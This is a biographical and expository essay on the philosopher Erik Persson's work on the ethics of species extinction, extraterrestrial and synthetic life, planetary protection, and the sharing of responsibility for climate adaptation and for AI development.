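# Erik Persson: from the ethics of extinction to the responsibility of AI developers

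## Training at Lund and the thesis on extinction, 2005–2008, with its later extensions

Erik Persson is a Swedish philosopher at Lund University who works on applied ethics. The Lund staff page, *Erik Persson* (2021), lists Persson as Reader in Practical Philosophy, with research on biodiversity, climate change, AI and space exploration. Persson teaches environmental, animal, engineering, healthcare, AI and space ethics. Persson's research first asked why it is wrong to drive a species to extinction. It then turned to extraterrestrial and artificial life and later, with the political scientist Maria Hedlund, to who should steer AI.

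Swedish universities teach philosophy as two subjects. Practical philosophy covers ethics, value theory and political philosophy, and theoretical philosophy covers areas such as knowledge, logic and language. "Reader" translates *docent*, a title universities give to people who have done substantial research and teaching since their doctorate. A licentiate is a research degree with its own thesis, roughly halfway to the doctorate.

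Much of the later work on AI relies on the concept of forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to make sure that some future state of affairs comes about. Backward-looking responsibility, by contrast, means being open to blame or praise for something that has already happened.

Persson's first listed publication, from 2005, is a report on a Socratic dialogue about the concept of risk, printed in a volume on agriculture and forestry. Persson completed a licentiate thesis in 2006 and a doctoral thesis in 2008, both at Lund and supervised by Dan Egonsson. In the acknowledgements to the licentiate thesis, Persson also thanks a PhD study group at the Lund University Centre for Sustainability Studies, the philosophy seminar at the Royal Institute of Technology, and a foundation, Stiftelsen Oscar och Lilli Lamms minne, that paid for part of the work (*What is Wrong with Extinction?*). Two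 readers of the doctoral manuscript, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, had written on the different meanings of "intrinsic value", and the thesis relies on their distinctions. Persson defended the doctoral thesis on 13 December 2008 (*What is Wrong with Extinction?*, 2008). The opponent, who questions the candidate at a Swedish defence, was Anders Melin of the Centre for Theology and Religious Studies.

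### The usual answer and what it leaves out

Persson's thesis, *What is Wrong with Extinction?* (2008), starts from the intuition that knowingly causing a species to go extinct is at least prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless some weightier reason justifies it. He treats this as a test case that any serious moral theory should be able to handle, and examines the candidate theories one at a time to see how much of the intuition each can explain. This method leaves the intuition itself untested, and his remarks about what most people feel rest largely on his own impression.

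Most policy documents on species loss assume what Persson calls anthropocentric instrumentalism. On this view only humans count morally, and other species have only instrumental value, that is, value as a means to something else. They supply food, medicine, timber and fuel, attract tourists, and contribute to the services that ecosystems perform. All human nutrients come from other species, and some wild plants and animals will probably become future crops and livestock. But people do not need every species that supplies protein. Once farmers have domesticated one productive animal, its less productive wild rivals lose their importance, and humans have eaten a large number of species to extinction. Persson (2006) had already concluded in *What is Wrong with Extinction?* that a species' usefulness is sometimes a reason to exploit it, even to extinction.

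Persson recommends the precautionary principle because nobody knows what most species contribute and extinction is irreversible. Under this principle, serious possible harm can justify protective action before the harm is proven, which favours preserving species.

The other is the interests of future generations, who will bear the loss from exploitation that profits people now. This runs into the non-identity problem, because today's choices affect which people will be born, and those people can hardly complain that a different choice would have left them better off. Persson responds by speaking of a duty to consider future interests instead of duties to particular future people. Persson also rejects the suggestion that later generations will know enough to look after themselves, because it extrapolates from past progress, which a collapse in biodiversity might end. Besides, a person's ability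 to cope with a problem does not entitle anyone else to impose it. Persson grants that the duty may not hold for those who ground morality in a contract or in membership of a shared community, both established positions.

Even with these additions, Persson thinks something is missing, and his thesis illustrates this with an imagined meeting of slave owners in the American South in the early nineteenth century. Slave ships are arriving less often, and slaves work badly after their owners have whipped them too hard. One owner urges wiser treatment so that the system can last for their children and grandchildren: "we need a more sustainable development of the slave trade!" A modern observer sees at once that the owners are wrong to care only about the slaves' output and not at all about the slaves. Persson suspects a similar fault in preserving a species only so that people can keep harvesting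 it.

As an argument the analogy goes only so far. Slaves are individuals with interests of their own, and whether a species is anything like that is exactly the point in dispute. Persson adds a case from the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in which space travellers find life on another planet and wipe it out. No human loses a resource, and still it seems wrong. (Persson took up the moral standing of extraterrestrial life in its own right in 2012.)

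### Why species have no interests

Ecocentrism explains the intuition most directly. Its defenders, including Callicott, Holmes Rolston III and Lawrence Johnson, hold that species have moral standing, meaning that moral agents owe them consideration for their own sake, not just for the sake of their members or of people. Persson raises two difficulties with this view.

The first difficulty for ecocentrism is that biologists and philosophers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species without settling on one. The most popular definition of the late twentieth century identifies a species with an interbreeding population, which leaves out every organism that reproduces asexually. Species also shade into one another over evolutionary time, so biologists who need a sharp line have to draw it to suit their own purposes. Persson accepts that a thing can exist without sharp boundaries,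 so this problem is awkward for ecocentrism but doesn't refute it.

The second difficulty carries the argument, which runs in three steps:

- To have moral standing, a being must have interests that others can take into account.
- Something is in a being's interest only if it is good from that being's own point of view.
- Only a sentient being, one able to have experiences such as pain and pleasure, has a point of view.

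Persson illustrates this with a broken computer. The computer may display a warning based on criteria a programmer gave it, but it is the owner, not the computer, who minds that it is broken. Species are in the same position as the computer, since "there is nothing it is like for a species to be culled".

Ecocentrists reply that requiring sentience begs the question in favour of creatures like us. Rolston objects that it subordinates everything else to one late product of evolution. Persson answers that the requirement does not imply that sentience is good. Someone could regret that sentience ever evolved and still hold that things matter only to beings who have it.

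Johnson has a better argument. An athlete collapses over the finish line and dies before anyone can tell her that she has won. Victory was in her interest although she never experienced it, so interests need not consist of experiences, and perhaps beings without experiences can have interests too. Persson agrees that interests need not consist of experiences, since people care about things they will never live to see, such as how their grandchildren fare. But the athlete was a subject who could want to win. If she is replaced by a robot that has never experienced anything, the example is no longer convincing.

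Persson replies to Callicott's claim that pain is mainly information about bodily damage that pain also moves the animal to act, and can do so only because it feels bad. He uses an argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober against the idea that species have goals built into their natural tendencies. Most species that ever existed have died out, so by that reasoning extinction may be their goal.

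The argument is persuasive if one accepts that an interest must be something its holder could care about. Someone who thinks that a tree can suffer a morally relevant harm without minding it will reject the second step. Persson defends that step partly by appealing to what "interest" plausibly means and partly by pointing to the failure of the rival accounts, but a better rival account is still possible.

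Philosophers still disagree along these lines. Rolston holds that species are living historical forms whose value does not depend on anyone's valuing them, and he calls human-caused extinction a "superkilling". Ian Smith has argued more recently that a species has a good of its own, which lies in its ability to flourish. Ronald Sandler rejects objective value and traces the worth of species to people's preferences and world views, which is close to Persson's own position. On both views, a species that nobody cares about gets no protection from this kind of value. Giving moral standing only to individuals raises a further objection, that the last animal of its kind then seems to count for no more than a member of a common species.

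### Species as ends, and animals as parties to the dispute

Persson responds to that last worry in two parts. The first begins with the phrase "intrinsic value", which philosophers use in at least five senses. Three matter here: value as an end, value that exists whether or not anyone does the valuing, and moral standing. Something can easily have one of these without the others. A collector, for example, can treasure an ancient vase for its own sake without owing it anything. Persson thinks that ecocentrists constantly shift from one sense to another, and that much of Rolston's writing succeeds as an argument for valuing species but not for having duties to them, as when he praises the Florida panther as a handsome, highly evolved animal.

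So people can value species as ends. Anyone who helps to destroy such a species fails to give due weight to the interests of the people who value it. This takes the human-centred account well beyond resources, but it protects species unevenly. People mostly have to learn to appreciate wild species, and few will care about the loss of a beetle that only experts can tell from similar ones. Persson thinks objective value would be no improvement, because nobody can establish which things have it, and a value independent of every valuer gives no one a duty.

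The second part covers other animals. Killing sentient animals wrongs them whether or not their species is in danger, which fits many people's hostility to whaling even when whale stocks are healthy. Most species are not sentient, but they feed and shelter animals that are, and Persson judges the number of species with no use to any sentient being to be "very small, not to say negligible". His argument depends heavily on that ecological estimate, which the philosopher Bryan Norton has denied.

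On San Clemente Island, off California, feral goats were eating the last remaining plants of three endangered species. The authorities moved some goats and shot a few thousand. Rolston approves of this. Persson expects that someone who gives moral standing to sentient beings would hardly accept such killing for the plants' sake. He adds that culling seldom works for long, since the survivors breed and newcomers move in. This second point is less convincing for an island, where no goats wander in and hunters can remove the whole population.

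The thesis ends with several explanations of why causing extinction is wrong, all based on duties to respect the interests of individual sentient animals, including humans. Any conflict between preserving a species and something else is therefore a conflict between individuals, not between individuals and a species. This account explains why most extinctions are wrong, but it doesn't explain why it would be wrong to cause the extinction of a plant that no animal needs and no person values. In such cases it falls short of the intuition the thesis was meant to explain.

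### Two extensions from 2016

A species' usefulness is a weak reason to protect it when another species could do the same job. By one estimate, an ecosystem can lose between 20 and 50 per cent of its species before the losses threaten the system. In *Option value, substitutable species and ecosystem services*, Persson (2016) responds to this problem with the idea of option value, which is related to the thesis's section on "choice value". Something has option value when it provides an alternative way of promoting something else of value. For example, many shoppers switched to other fish when overfishing made cod scarce. Persson concludes that they were lucky to have the other fish, not that cod is dispensable.

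Wild bees are the more serious case. According to one source, 75 per cent of the world's food crops depend on pollination by animals. Many bee species can pollinate crops, some better than others. Persson advises against ranking them by present performance, because a species that is a poor pollinator now may be the best one when conditions change.

Persson distinguishes personal from global option value to answer the objection that money is the ultimate option because it can buy almost anything. A fisherman who sells the last cod has more options than before, but there is now one thing fewer that anyone, including the fisherman, can buy. Persson also denies that ten new car models would make up for a lost species by widening choice elsewhere. He gives two reasons. A manufacturer can always launch a car later, but extinction is permanent. Species also stand near the start of many chains of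 value, some of which lead to human survival, while cars stand near the end of theirs.

Persson claims only that option value will outweigh most of the projects that threaten replaceable species, not that it makes those species as valuable as irreplaceable ones. The paper contains no calculation to support his claim. A second pollinator of a crop is plainly worth having, but a developer will propose to sacrifice the fiftieth, and the argument gives no way to tell how much that one adds.

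The other paper returns to precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the basic idea as "better safe than sorry" and notes how controversial it is to turn this into a principle. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, written at Umeå University, compares the most influential formulations, including the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They all indicate when to take extra care, Persson finds, and none specifies what to do. The principle is therefore best read as a list of circumstances, each of which justifies more caution than a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend:

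- **The decision affects values that ordinary methods tend to underrate**, such as health and the environment. An oil pipeline through a sensitive nature area is Persson's example.
- **The possible loss is severe, irreversible and irreplaceable.** Persson takes a comparison from the philosopher Per Sandin: an insurance company maximises expected profit, except where bankruptcy is among the possible outcomes.
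- **Acting in time matters at least as much as being right.** Regulators waited for conclusive proof about asbestos and about lead in petrol, and people suffered avoidable harm in the meantime.
- **Missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm.** This may hold for a county that wants to stock a lake with a popular fish that could turn out to be invasive.

This reading refutes the charge that the principle contradicts itself. If a pesticide would save human lives but damage an ecosystem, the principle calls for extra care over both, however the authorities weigh one against the other. But Persson leaves the people affected to decide how severe a harm must be and when speed matters more than certainty, so some of the vagueness that critics complained of remains. His list also partly revises the principle, since it includes irreplaceability, which none of the standard formulations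 mentions. Persson adds it because a bankruptcy, though final for the company, may not call for extra precaution from society, since the owner can start another company and the employees can find new jobs. It calls for extra precaution only if nothing can replace what the company provided. In the 2008 thesis, precaution could require people to abandon a project, whereas the 2016 version requires only that they take extra care with it.

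## Life beyond Earth and artificial life, 2012–2021

Callicott's space travellers were only a thought experiment in the thesis, but four years later Persson treated their situation as a practical possibility. In *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, published in the journal *Astrobiology*, Persson (2012) asked what people would owe to organisms from another world. Astrobiologists mostly expect that any life elsewhere in the solar system will be simple, probably microbial. Persson counts it as an advantage that nobody has found any yet, because environmental ethics on Earth has usually come after the damage.

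### What alien microbes would be owed

Persson takes four accounts of moral standing from environmental ethics and applies each to life from elsewhere.

| Account | What has moral standing | Microbes on another world |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Humans, or beings with humanlike reason or language | None |
| Sentientism | All sentient beings and nothing else | None, unless they turn out to be sentient |
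| Biocentrism | Every living thing | Each microbe |
| Ecocentrism | Species and ecosystems as well as organisms | Mainly the species and its environment; in one version, nothing |

Anthropocentrists usually appeal to reason, language or the capacity to take part in a moral community, and seldom to species membership alone. Aliens might have far more of these capacities than humans do. If aliens were as far above humans in these respects as humans think they are above cattle, humans who eat cattle could hardly object to being treated the same way. Anthropocentrists could redraw the criterion to exclude aliens, but then they would be fitting their argument to a conclusion they had already chosen.

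Biocentrists usually argue that all organisms are goal-directed. Persson replies that an organism can grow or move in some direction without the result mattering to it. He also objects that if every microbe has moral standing, washing one's hands becomes a moral problem. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who defends microbes' standing, has accepted that nobody could put the principle into practice. Persson answers that a rule nobody can follow is not an ethical principle. Some biocentrists hold instead that all living things count, but not equally. Persson asks what justifies the ranking, since a human is no more alive than a plant. But a biocentrist could borrow Persson's way of settling conflicts between animals, which gives every being the same standing and compares how strong their interests are. It would then be difficult to say how strong a bacterium's interest in surviving is.

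Ecocentrism has the widest range of implications. Some versions protect even lifeless worlds from alteration. Callicott's version, the land ethic, derives moral standing from the kinship and interdependence of life on Earth, so it excludes any organism unrelated to that life.

Persson favours sentientism because, as he argued in his thesis, only a being with a point of view has interests. It doesn't matter where the being comes from or what it is made of. A sentient robot, computer program or cloud would count morally, whether or not biologists called it alive. The hard part would be recognising sentience in something very unlike an Earth animal, and then working out what is good or bad for it. Persson advises studying such beings from a distance before making contact.

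In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers agrees with Persson that moral standing requires consciousness but denies that it requires pleasure or suffering. A being that perceived and thought without feeling anything as good or bad would have moral standing for Chalmers but not for Persson. The disagreement makes no difference to microbes, which probably aren't conscious, but it could matter a great deal for a conscious machine.

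Microbes without moral standing can still have value, as a means and as an end. Space agencies sterilise spacecraft bound for Mars, killing Earth microbes to protect any that may live there. This practice would be hard to defend if all microbes had equal moral standing. Persson explains it by arguing that people would value Martian microbes more, because they would be new and perhaps unrelated to anything on Earth.

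Others think this makes the microbes' worth depend too much on human interest. Cockell (2016), in *The Ethical Status of Microbial Life on Earth and Elsewhere*, defends the intrinsic value of microbial life. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes* (2022), proposes that microbes under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa would make the universe better, whatever anyone felt about them. He suggests that sufficiently sophisticated artificial life might matter in the same way. Persson had already rejected value of this kind in his thesis. On his view, protection depends on people continuing to care. They would surely care about the first alien microbe, but it is less clear that they would care about the twentieth, although Persson expects life on each world to be different enough to interest them.

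### How long to look before concluding that nothing is there

In *What Does It Take to Establish that a World Is Uninhabited Prior to Exploitation?*, Persson (2014) reviewed every volume of four journals on astrobiology and space business and found no attempt to specify when scientists may declare a world lifeless. A single discovery would prove that a world is inhabited, but failed searches can only increase confidence that it is not.

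Scientists can't determine how confident to be that a world is lifeless from how often searches find life there, although they often derive probabilities from frequencies. If even one search in a hundred finds life, the world has life, and if none does, a frequency of zero doesn't show how confident they should be that it has none. Persson proposes that confidence should depend on the number, diversity and quality of the observations. A hundred tests of the same spot with the same instrument add little to the first few, and a flawed instrument adds nothing wherever it is used.

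How confident people need to be about whether a world has life depends on why they want to know. A scientist who is merely curious can wait decades for a better instrument, but someone who plans to exploit the world cannot, and their mistake could destroy the life there or expose people to dangerous organisms. Persson therefore wants a separate threshold for each case, and thinks ethics should influence only the second. Even there, ethical concerns should affect how much evidence people demand, but not the research methods or the assessment of how strongly the results support a conclusion.

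Investors will want a low threshold, while people worried about extinction will want a high one. Persson gives priority to avoiding extinction, which he considers several orders of magnitude worse than a lost opportunity. But he rejects endless delay, since it would mean either banning exploitation altogether or allowing it wherever nobody had yet found life. He does not say where the threshold should be, but wants people to discuss it before the developers are ready to launch.

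### Planetary protection and the companies

Planetary protection means preventing the biological contamination of other worlds by Earth life, and of Earth by life from elsewhere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" but does not define it. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, supplies the details in guidelines that are not legally binding, though the major space agencies respect them. According to NASA's *Putting the Ethics into Planetary Protection* (2018), a mission searching for life must carry no more than a 1-in-10,000 risk that a single microbe on board will contaminate a potential habitat. The figure goes back to a 1963 study by Leonard Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who expected three-quarters of life-seeking missions to Mars to return no useful data.

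Persson (2017), in *Ethics and the Potential Conflicts between Astrobiology, Planetary Protection, and Commercial Use of Space*, describes conflicts that will arise over these rules. It is a three-page plan for a NASA-funded project at the Center of Theological Inquiry in Princeton, so it contains questions but no findings. Astrobiologists need planetary protection because stray Earth microbes could produce a false discovery or wipe out native life before anyone detected it, but their own probes could carry those microbes. Astronauts cannot be sterilised, and treatment harsh enough to kill some bacteria would damage a rover's electronics. Companies will add to the conflicts because they will want to end searches that scientists want to continue, and their operations will probably disturb a world more than research does.

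Persson developed the plan in a 2019 book chapter, *A Philosophical Outlook on Potential Conflicts*. COSPAR's stated aim is to protect possible life for as long as scientists need to find and study it. The guidelines therefore protect alien life only as a source of knowledge, and only for a limited time. Persson argues that people would also value any extraterrestrial life for its own sake, simply because it is alive and from elsewhere. That value would remain after the research ended, so he wants to abolish the time limit.

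In *Planetary Protection, commercial space flight and the value of extraterrestrial life*, Persson (2017) also gives a tactical reason: companies under competitive pressure will look for savings, and a rule that serves only astrobiologists will not impress them. But the general public is fascinated by alien life and could be an ally. Persson recommends adopting a broader justification for the rules at a high political level before companies land anywhere habitable. The 2019 chapter suggests a separate interplanetary environmental treaty.

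NASA's article also describes an appeal like Persson's by Brent Sherwood and Adrian Ponce of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Michael Waltemathe of Ruhr University Bochum, who want the public to help decide what risk of contamination is acceptable. A committee of the US National Academies had looked at the ethics in 2018 but made no recommendations because it judged that the discussion was not advanced enough.

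### A mine on a world that might hold microbes

Suppose a company wants to extract metal from a world where microbes may live below the surface, and must first show that the world is probably lifeless. If the chance of life was one in two before anyone looked, and each search would detect existing life half the time, five independent failures would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. If the initial chance was one in ten, they would reduce it to about a third of 1 per cent. Diversity matters because five runs of one instrument at one site are not independent. Persson's three factors describe the searches but omit how likely life was before they began. COSPAR's guidelines take this into account, with stricter requirements for Mars and Europa than for most asteroids.

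If a drill brought up living microbes, then on Persson's view the company would owe the microbes nothing and could kill some of them, but wiping them out would wrong the people who value them. An ecocentrist would reach almost the same conclusion, but for the sake of the species. A biocentrist would already have objected when the company sterilised the drill. In practice, Persson's view conflicts with COSPAR's stated purpose, under which mining could go ahead once scientists had finished their studies.

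It is less clear how firmly Persson can refuse the company. In 2012 he granted that other interests can override the interests of those who value a thing. Two years later he wrote that the gains from exploitation cannot outweigh the duty to protect life on another world, sentient or not. If that duty towards microbes comes from how much people care about them, a rich enough deposit might outweigh it. Persson can reply that extinction is irreversible, as he does for species on Earth, but that makes the loss very large, and a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

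If the searches find nothing and the company may proceed, there is still the question of whether to preserve the landscape itself. In *Ethics for an uninhabited planet*, a 2019 chapter about Mars, Persson considers a compromise in which people settle some parts of a lifeless planet and leave others untouched. He thinks this is the more promising of two approaches but does not commit to it.

### Life that people make

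Either alien organisms or organisms that chemists built from scratch would be the first known life unrelated to life on Earth. Persson combined the study of both in "A Plurality of Lives", a research group that the Pufendorf Institute for Advanced Studies at Lund funded and hosted in the academic year 2016–2017. He led its twelve researchers, each from a different discipline, who met one day a week. Maria Hedlund was the political scientist, and the group was her first documented collaboration with Persson. Anders Melin, the opponent at Persson's thesis defence, was also a member.

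The group wanted to know how a second origin of life would change people's understanding of life. Definitions of life usually list necessary properties, but it is easy to find counterexamples. Mules cannot reproduce, and fire has a kind of metabolism, as Lund University explained in an article about the group. The researchers turned instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which things that share a name, such as games, can have overlapping similarities without any single feature common to all of them. Asked about AI, the cognitive scientist Christian Balkenius said that a machine would count as alive only if it could reproduce or repair itself, and learn beyond its programming.

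In 2017 Persson and the biologist Jessica Abbott edited the group's Swedish anthology, *LIV – Utomjordiskt, syntetiskt, artificiellt* ("Life: extraterrestrial, synthetic, artificial"). In its chapter on who is responsible for AI, *Artificiell intelligens: vems ansvar?*, Hedlund (2017) examined how decision-makers and their advisers reasoned about ethics, democracy and responsibility in political initiatives on robots and AI. Hedlund also raised the problem that democratic decisions about AI are hard to make when politicians depend so heavily on experts.

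The same concern appears in the group's project report, *How Will the Emerging Plurality of Lives Change…* (Persson, Abbott and colleagues, 2019), which Hedlund co-signed. Persson and his colleagues include AI among the possible second origins of life because machines are approaching a degree of autonomy previously found only in living beings. They leave open whether moral standing and accountability could extend to autonomous robots. They are more definite about new forms of life in general, arguing that policy-makers need expert advice, that experts may come to dominate at citizens' expense, and that a matter concerning all humanity requires real democratic influence. By 2019 one of the group's grant applications had succeeded, and it was for a project on responsibility for AI.

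If Persson is right about sentience, whether a machine is alive has little bearing on its moral standing. The group's question is more relevant to how much people would value such things, a subject Persson had discussed in a chapter of the anthology. In *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life*, Persson (2021) returned to the subject in English, asking whether life would lose value as an end if people learned to engineer it from non-living material.

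One worry is that life would no longer be unique. Persson compares it with the *Mona Lisa*, which has kept its value despite countless reproductions, although people care little about losing a postcard of it. Another worry is that people may value life partly because nobody can make it. Persson answers that being first is always a greater achievement than repeating something. This answer is less convincing because he assumes that life on Earth had no maker, which would make it nobody's achievement. He concludes that existing life would probably keep its value but that people might value synthetic life less, a prospect he finds disturbing.

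Joachim Boldt and Oliver Müller had raised a different fear, that describing organisms as machine-like artefacts may weaken respect for higher forms of life. *Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology* rejects this fear as unfounded. But for Persson the value of life lies in people's attitudes to it, so whether that value would fall is partly a question for psychologists. He concedes that until synthetic life exists, nobody can be sure how attitudes will change.

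Persson has also helped build an institutional base for this research at Lund. He coordinates the Space Humanities platform with the historian of ideas David Dunér, another member of the Pufendorf group. Their *Invitation to the official inauguration of the research platform Space Humanities* describes it as a platform for humanities and social science research on space exploration, covering subjects from law and politics to ethics. It is meant to start new projects, support funding applications and organise workshops and summer schools. Persson's topic at the inauguration was the philosophy of astrobiology, which he described in *Astrobiologins filosofi* (2021) as almost unknown in Sweden but growing fast abroad.

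## From climate responsibility to AI, 2019–2022

In 2019, Persson and Maria Hedlund began the project that made AI one of his main subjects. The Pufendorf group reported winning a grant for research on responsibility for AI that same year. The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation funded Persson and Hedlund's project from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2023. Hedlund is an associate professor of political science at Lund who had already written about forward-looking responsibility in epigenetics, the study of changes in how genes work that don't alter the DNA sequence.

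According to Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two planned to identify realistic ways of dividing responsibility, that is, who should do what, when and under which circumstances. They would then compare the long-term effects on safety, democracy and the development of AI. The best arrangement would depend on how much people value each of the three, so they did not promise to find a single one. Leaving decisions to the companies that build AI, for instance, might speed up development but weaken citizens' control over it. They drew their method from research Persson was doing at the same time on climate change.

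### Who should adapt to climate change

Mitigation means limiting climate change, mainly by cutting emissions, while adaptation means preparing for its effects, such as floods. Persson studied adaptation with Kerstin Eriksson of the research institute RISE and Åsa Knaggård, a political scientist at Lund who led the project. The Swedish research council Formas funded the project, according to RISE's *Sustainable Distribution of Responsibility for Climate Adaptation*. Persson continued his climate research after taking up AI. RISE's *Responsibility for Climate Adaptation* describes a successor project, again with Knaggård and Persson, that runs to 2026.

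Knaggård, Persson and Eriksson (2020), in *Sustainable Distribution of Responsibility for Climate Change Adaptation*, set out the plan. They took five principles for distributing responsibility: equality, guilt or merit, ability, need and efficiency. They also divided responsibility for any protective measure into four tasks: deciding on it, carrying it out, paying for it and bearing the remaining risk.

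Their example is a sea wall. If responsibility depends on ability, the municipality will usually decide on the wall, because it knows most, and richer people will pay more. If it depends on guilt, people who bought property in risky places pay more. If it depends on need, the people threatened by the sea pay, since they have most to lose. Equality could mean that everyone pays the same fee, but the authors could not conceive of everyone having an equal part in the decision or the building work.

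Philosophers had mostly discussed how countries should share the burden of cutting emissions. In *A Fair Distribution of Responsibility for Climate Adaptation*, Persson, Eriksson and Knaggård (2021) read that literature until they stopped finding new principles, reduced the results to seven, and asked which would work within a town. Equal shares, making those who benefited from emissions pay, and requiring the same percentage cut from everyone did not work. Dividing responsibility by ability worked best, because it allows a comparison between a household, a company and a public authority.

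Desert assigns responsibility according to what someone has done. One household's emissions make no discernible difference to the climate, so they are a poor guide to who should pay for a flood barrier. The authors therefore based desert on risk instead. A property owner who paves over green land, so that less rainwater sinks into the ground, raises the neighbours' risk of flooding and should take on more responsibility. Persson and Hedlund later also based desert on risk when they applied it to AI.

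Persson, Knaggård and Eriksson also surveyed the public and reported the results in *Public Perceptions concerning Responsibility for Climate Change Adaptation* (2021). They invited 6,000 adults in six Swedish municipalities with growing flood risks, and 510 (8.5 per cent) completed the questionnaire. Every principle for sharing responsibility had some support, but equal shares had less than desert, ability, efficiency or need. On a scale from 1 to 7, 82 per cent chose 6 or 7 for the statement that companies with large emissions should take more responsibility for adaptation. Only 7 per cent agreed as strongly that each individual should make the decisions about adaptation. Respondents were more willing to say that inhabitants have a responsibility to influence their local government.

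The respondents were older and better educated than the population as a whole, and few supported the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing party. The authors therefore draw conclusions only about the sample. They wanted to know what people think because an arrangement that looks efficient in theory will not work if the people it affects consider it unfair, but they do not treat popularity as proof of fairness.

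### Five principles for AI

In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask how far individuals are morally responsible for guiding AI in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction. Should a consumer avoid an app that sells user data to questionable businesses? Should a citizen protest when the police use a biased system? The paper, which went online on 20 December 2021, concerns forward-looking responsibility and does not address whom to blame when an autonomous machine causes harm.

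Persson and Hedlund doubt that a company or a state can be responsible in the deepest sense, since it has no consciousness or preferences of its own. For practical purposes they treat both as responsible, as the law does. This lets them include individuals, companies and governments in one scheme, but it also means they have to compare very different actors.

**Effectiveness** has only instrumental value, but almost any goal is easier to reach if responsibility goes to those who can use it well. Most of it would then go to big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich countries, and some individuals would have far more than others. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether excluding ordinary people altogether would be most effective, a question that also divides environmentalists. But effectiveness cannot be the only principle, because here too an arrangement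 works only if it seems fair.

**Equality** could mean that everyone has the same share of responsibility. Differences in knowledge, power and money make that impossible, but governments and other institutions could reduce those differences, and would have to if morality required more equal shares. Equality could also mean dividing responsibility so that the risks and benefits of AI are spread as evenly as possible. Powerful organisations would then have a large role, because they are best able to achieve this. But Persson and Hedlund expect it to require wider participation too, since a more varied group will bring more perspectives to decisions about AI. They accept that wider participation has to be balanced against the benefits of expertise, though experts need not come from groups that are already influential.

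Persson and Hedlund base their case for wider participation on a link between responsibility and influence. They consider it immoral and irrational, for example, for an organisation's annual meeting to make the board responsible for the finances but forbid it to decide anything about them. In their view, anyone who assigns a responsibility must also grant the influence needed to fulfil it. Underrepresented groups that are given more responsibility for AI can therefore claim more influence, and exempting them from responsibility would give others an excuse to ignore them.

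**Desert** normally depends on past conduct, but Persson and Hedlund want to know who should guide what happens next. They therefore count creating risks as guilt and creating potential benefits as merit. Companies and governments then have more responsibility than most individuals, and people who work with AI have more than those who do not. This conflicts with equality because it gives more influence to those who already have the most. Hedlund and Persson examined the duties of AI experts separately in 2022.

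Merit also works differently here than in the climate papers, where a property owner who had reduced the risk of flooding owed less afterwards. With AI, someone who creates potential benefits acquires more responsibility, just like someone who creates risks. If helping and endangering both increase responsibility, control over the technology seems to matter more than desert, though Persson and Hedlund can say that responsibility is a burden for the guilty and an honour for the deserving. They acknowledge that control and desert will often coincide in practice.

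In this paper, **need** means vulnerability to the effects of AI. Climate ethicists usually treat need as a reason to ask less of people, so poor countries should pay less for cutting emissions, or nothing. A harsher version leaves those in danger to protect themselves. Persson and Hedlund also adapt Karl Marx's slogan about abilities and needs, so that those most able to guide AI should guide it to the benefit of the most vulnerable. They think exempting the vulnerable is riskier with AI than with emissions, because cutting emissions is mainly a burden, whereas people who help to guide AI also gain a say in what it becomes. Since individuals are typically more vulnerable than organisations, need supports giving individuals some responsibility, and more to the most vulnerable.

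**Ability** includes knowledge, money, control and political influence. Knowledge of ethics or political science may matter as much as technical skill. Companies, governments and influential individuals again rank first, and Persson and Hedlund warn that this could concentrate influence further. Ability also limits every other principle, because nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do ("ought implies can").

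That limit alone would excuse most citizens, but people can become more able. If equality or need gives a reason for a group to have more responsibility, its members may have a duty to learn what they need to know, and more capable people and institutions may have a duty to help them. Persson and Hedlund also consider the reverse of the maxim, "can implies ought". They reject it as a general rule because being able to build a technology is not a reason to build it. But they accept that when people already agree something should be done, those who can help should do so, as long as the burden on them is reasonable.

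### An illustration: a biased police system

Persson and Hedlund mention biased police systems only briefly, but such a case can illustrate all five principles. Suppose a company sells the police a program, trained on old arrest records, that predicts where crime will occur. Officers used to patrol one district more heavily and so made more arrests there, and the program now keeps sending them back. The government can regulate such programs, but a resident of the district whom officers stop every few weeks has little say over them.

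| Principle | Developer | Government | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Test and correct the program | Set standards and suspend programs that fail them | Report what the arrest records leave out |
| Equality | Open its decisions to the people affected | Reduce gaps in knowledge and power | Share in deciding how the police use the program |
| Desert | Much responsibility, for creating the risk | Much, if it approved or paid for the program | None |
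| Need | Use its skills to protect residents | Use its powers to protect residents | More responsibility on the authors' preferred view, less on the usual climate view |
| Ability | Much, because it understands the program | Much, because it can make rules | Little at first, more with test results and expert help |

Under all five principles, the developer and the government have substantial duties, so we can conclude that both must act without ranking the principles. Deciding what to do is harder when the principles support different actions. Suppose the developer could correct the program fastest by working alone, while residents want a vote on whether the police should use it at all. Effectiveness supports letting the developer work alone, while equality supports holding the vote.

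Persson and Hedlund offer no rule for choosing between the principles. They examine only whether each one could apply to AI, and they decline to judge its general merits. They note that principles often reinforce each other, as when people's acceptance of an arrangement makes it more effective. That would help the residents only if their opposition could stop the program from working, but police can use the software even if the district detests it.

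The resident's new responsibility could also become another burden. She would have to study the program, attend meetings and perhaps lose working time, while the company and the police carried on as before. Persson and Hedlund reply that responsibility is not only a burden, since it can bring influence and the satisfaction of knowing that one's decisions matter. Others must give her that influence and help her develop the abilities she needs. If they refuse, she has responsibility without the power to act on it, like the board that the annual meeting gave no say over the money.

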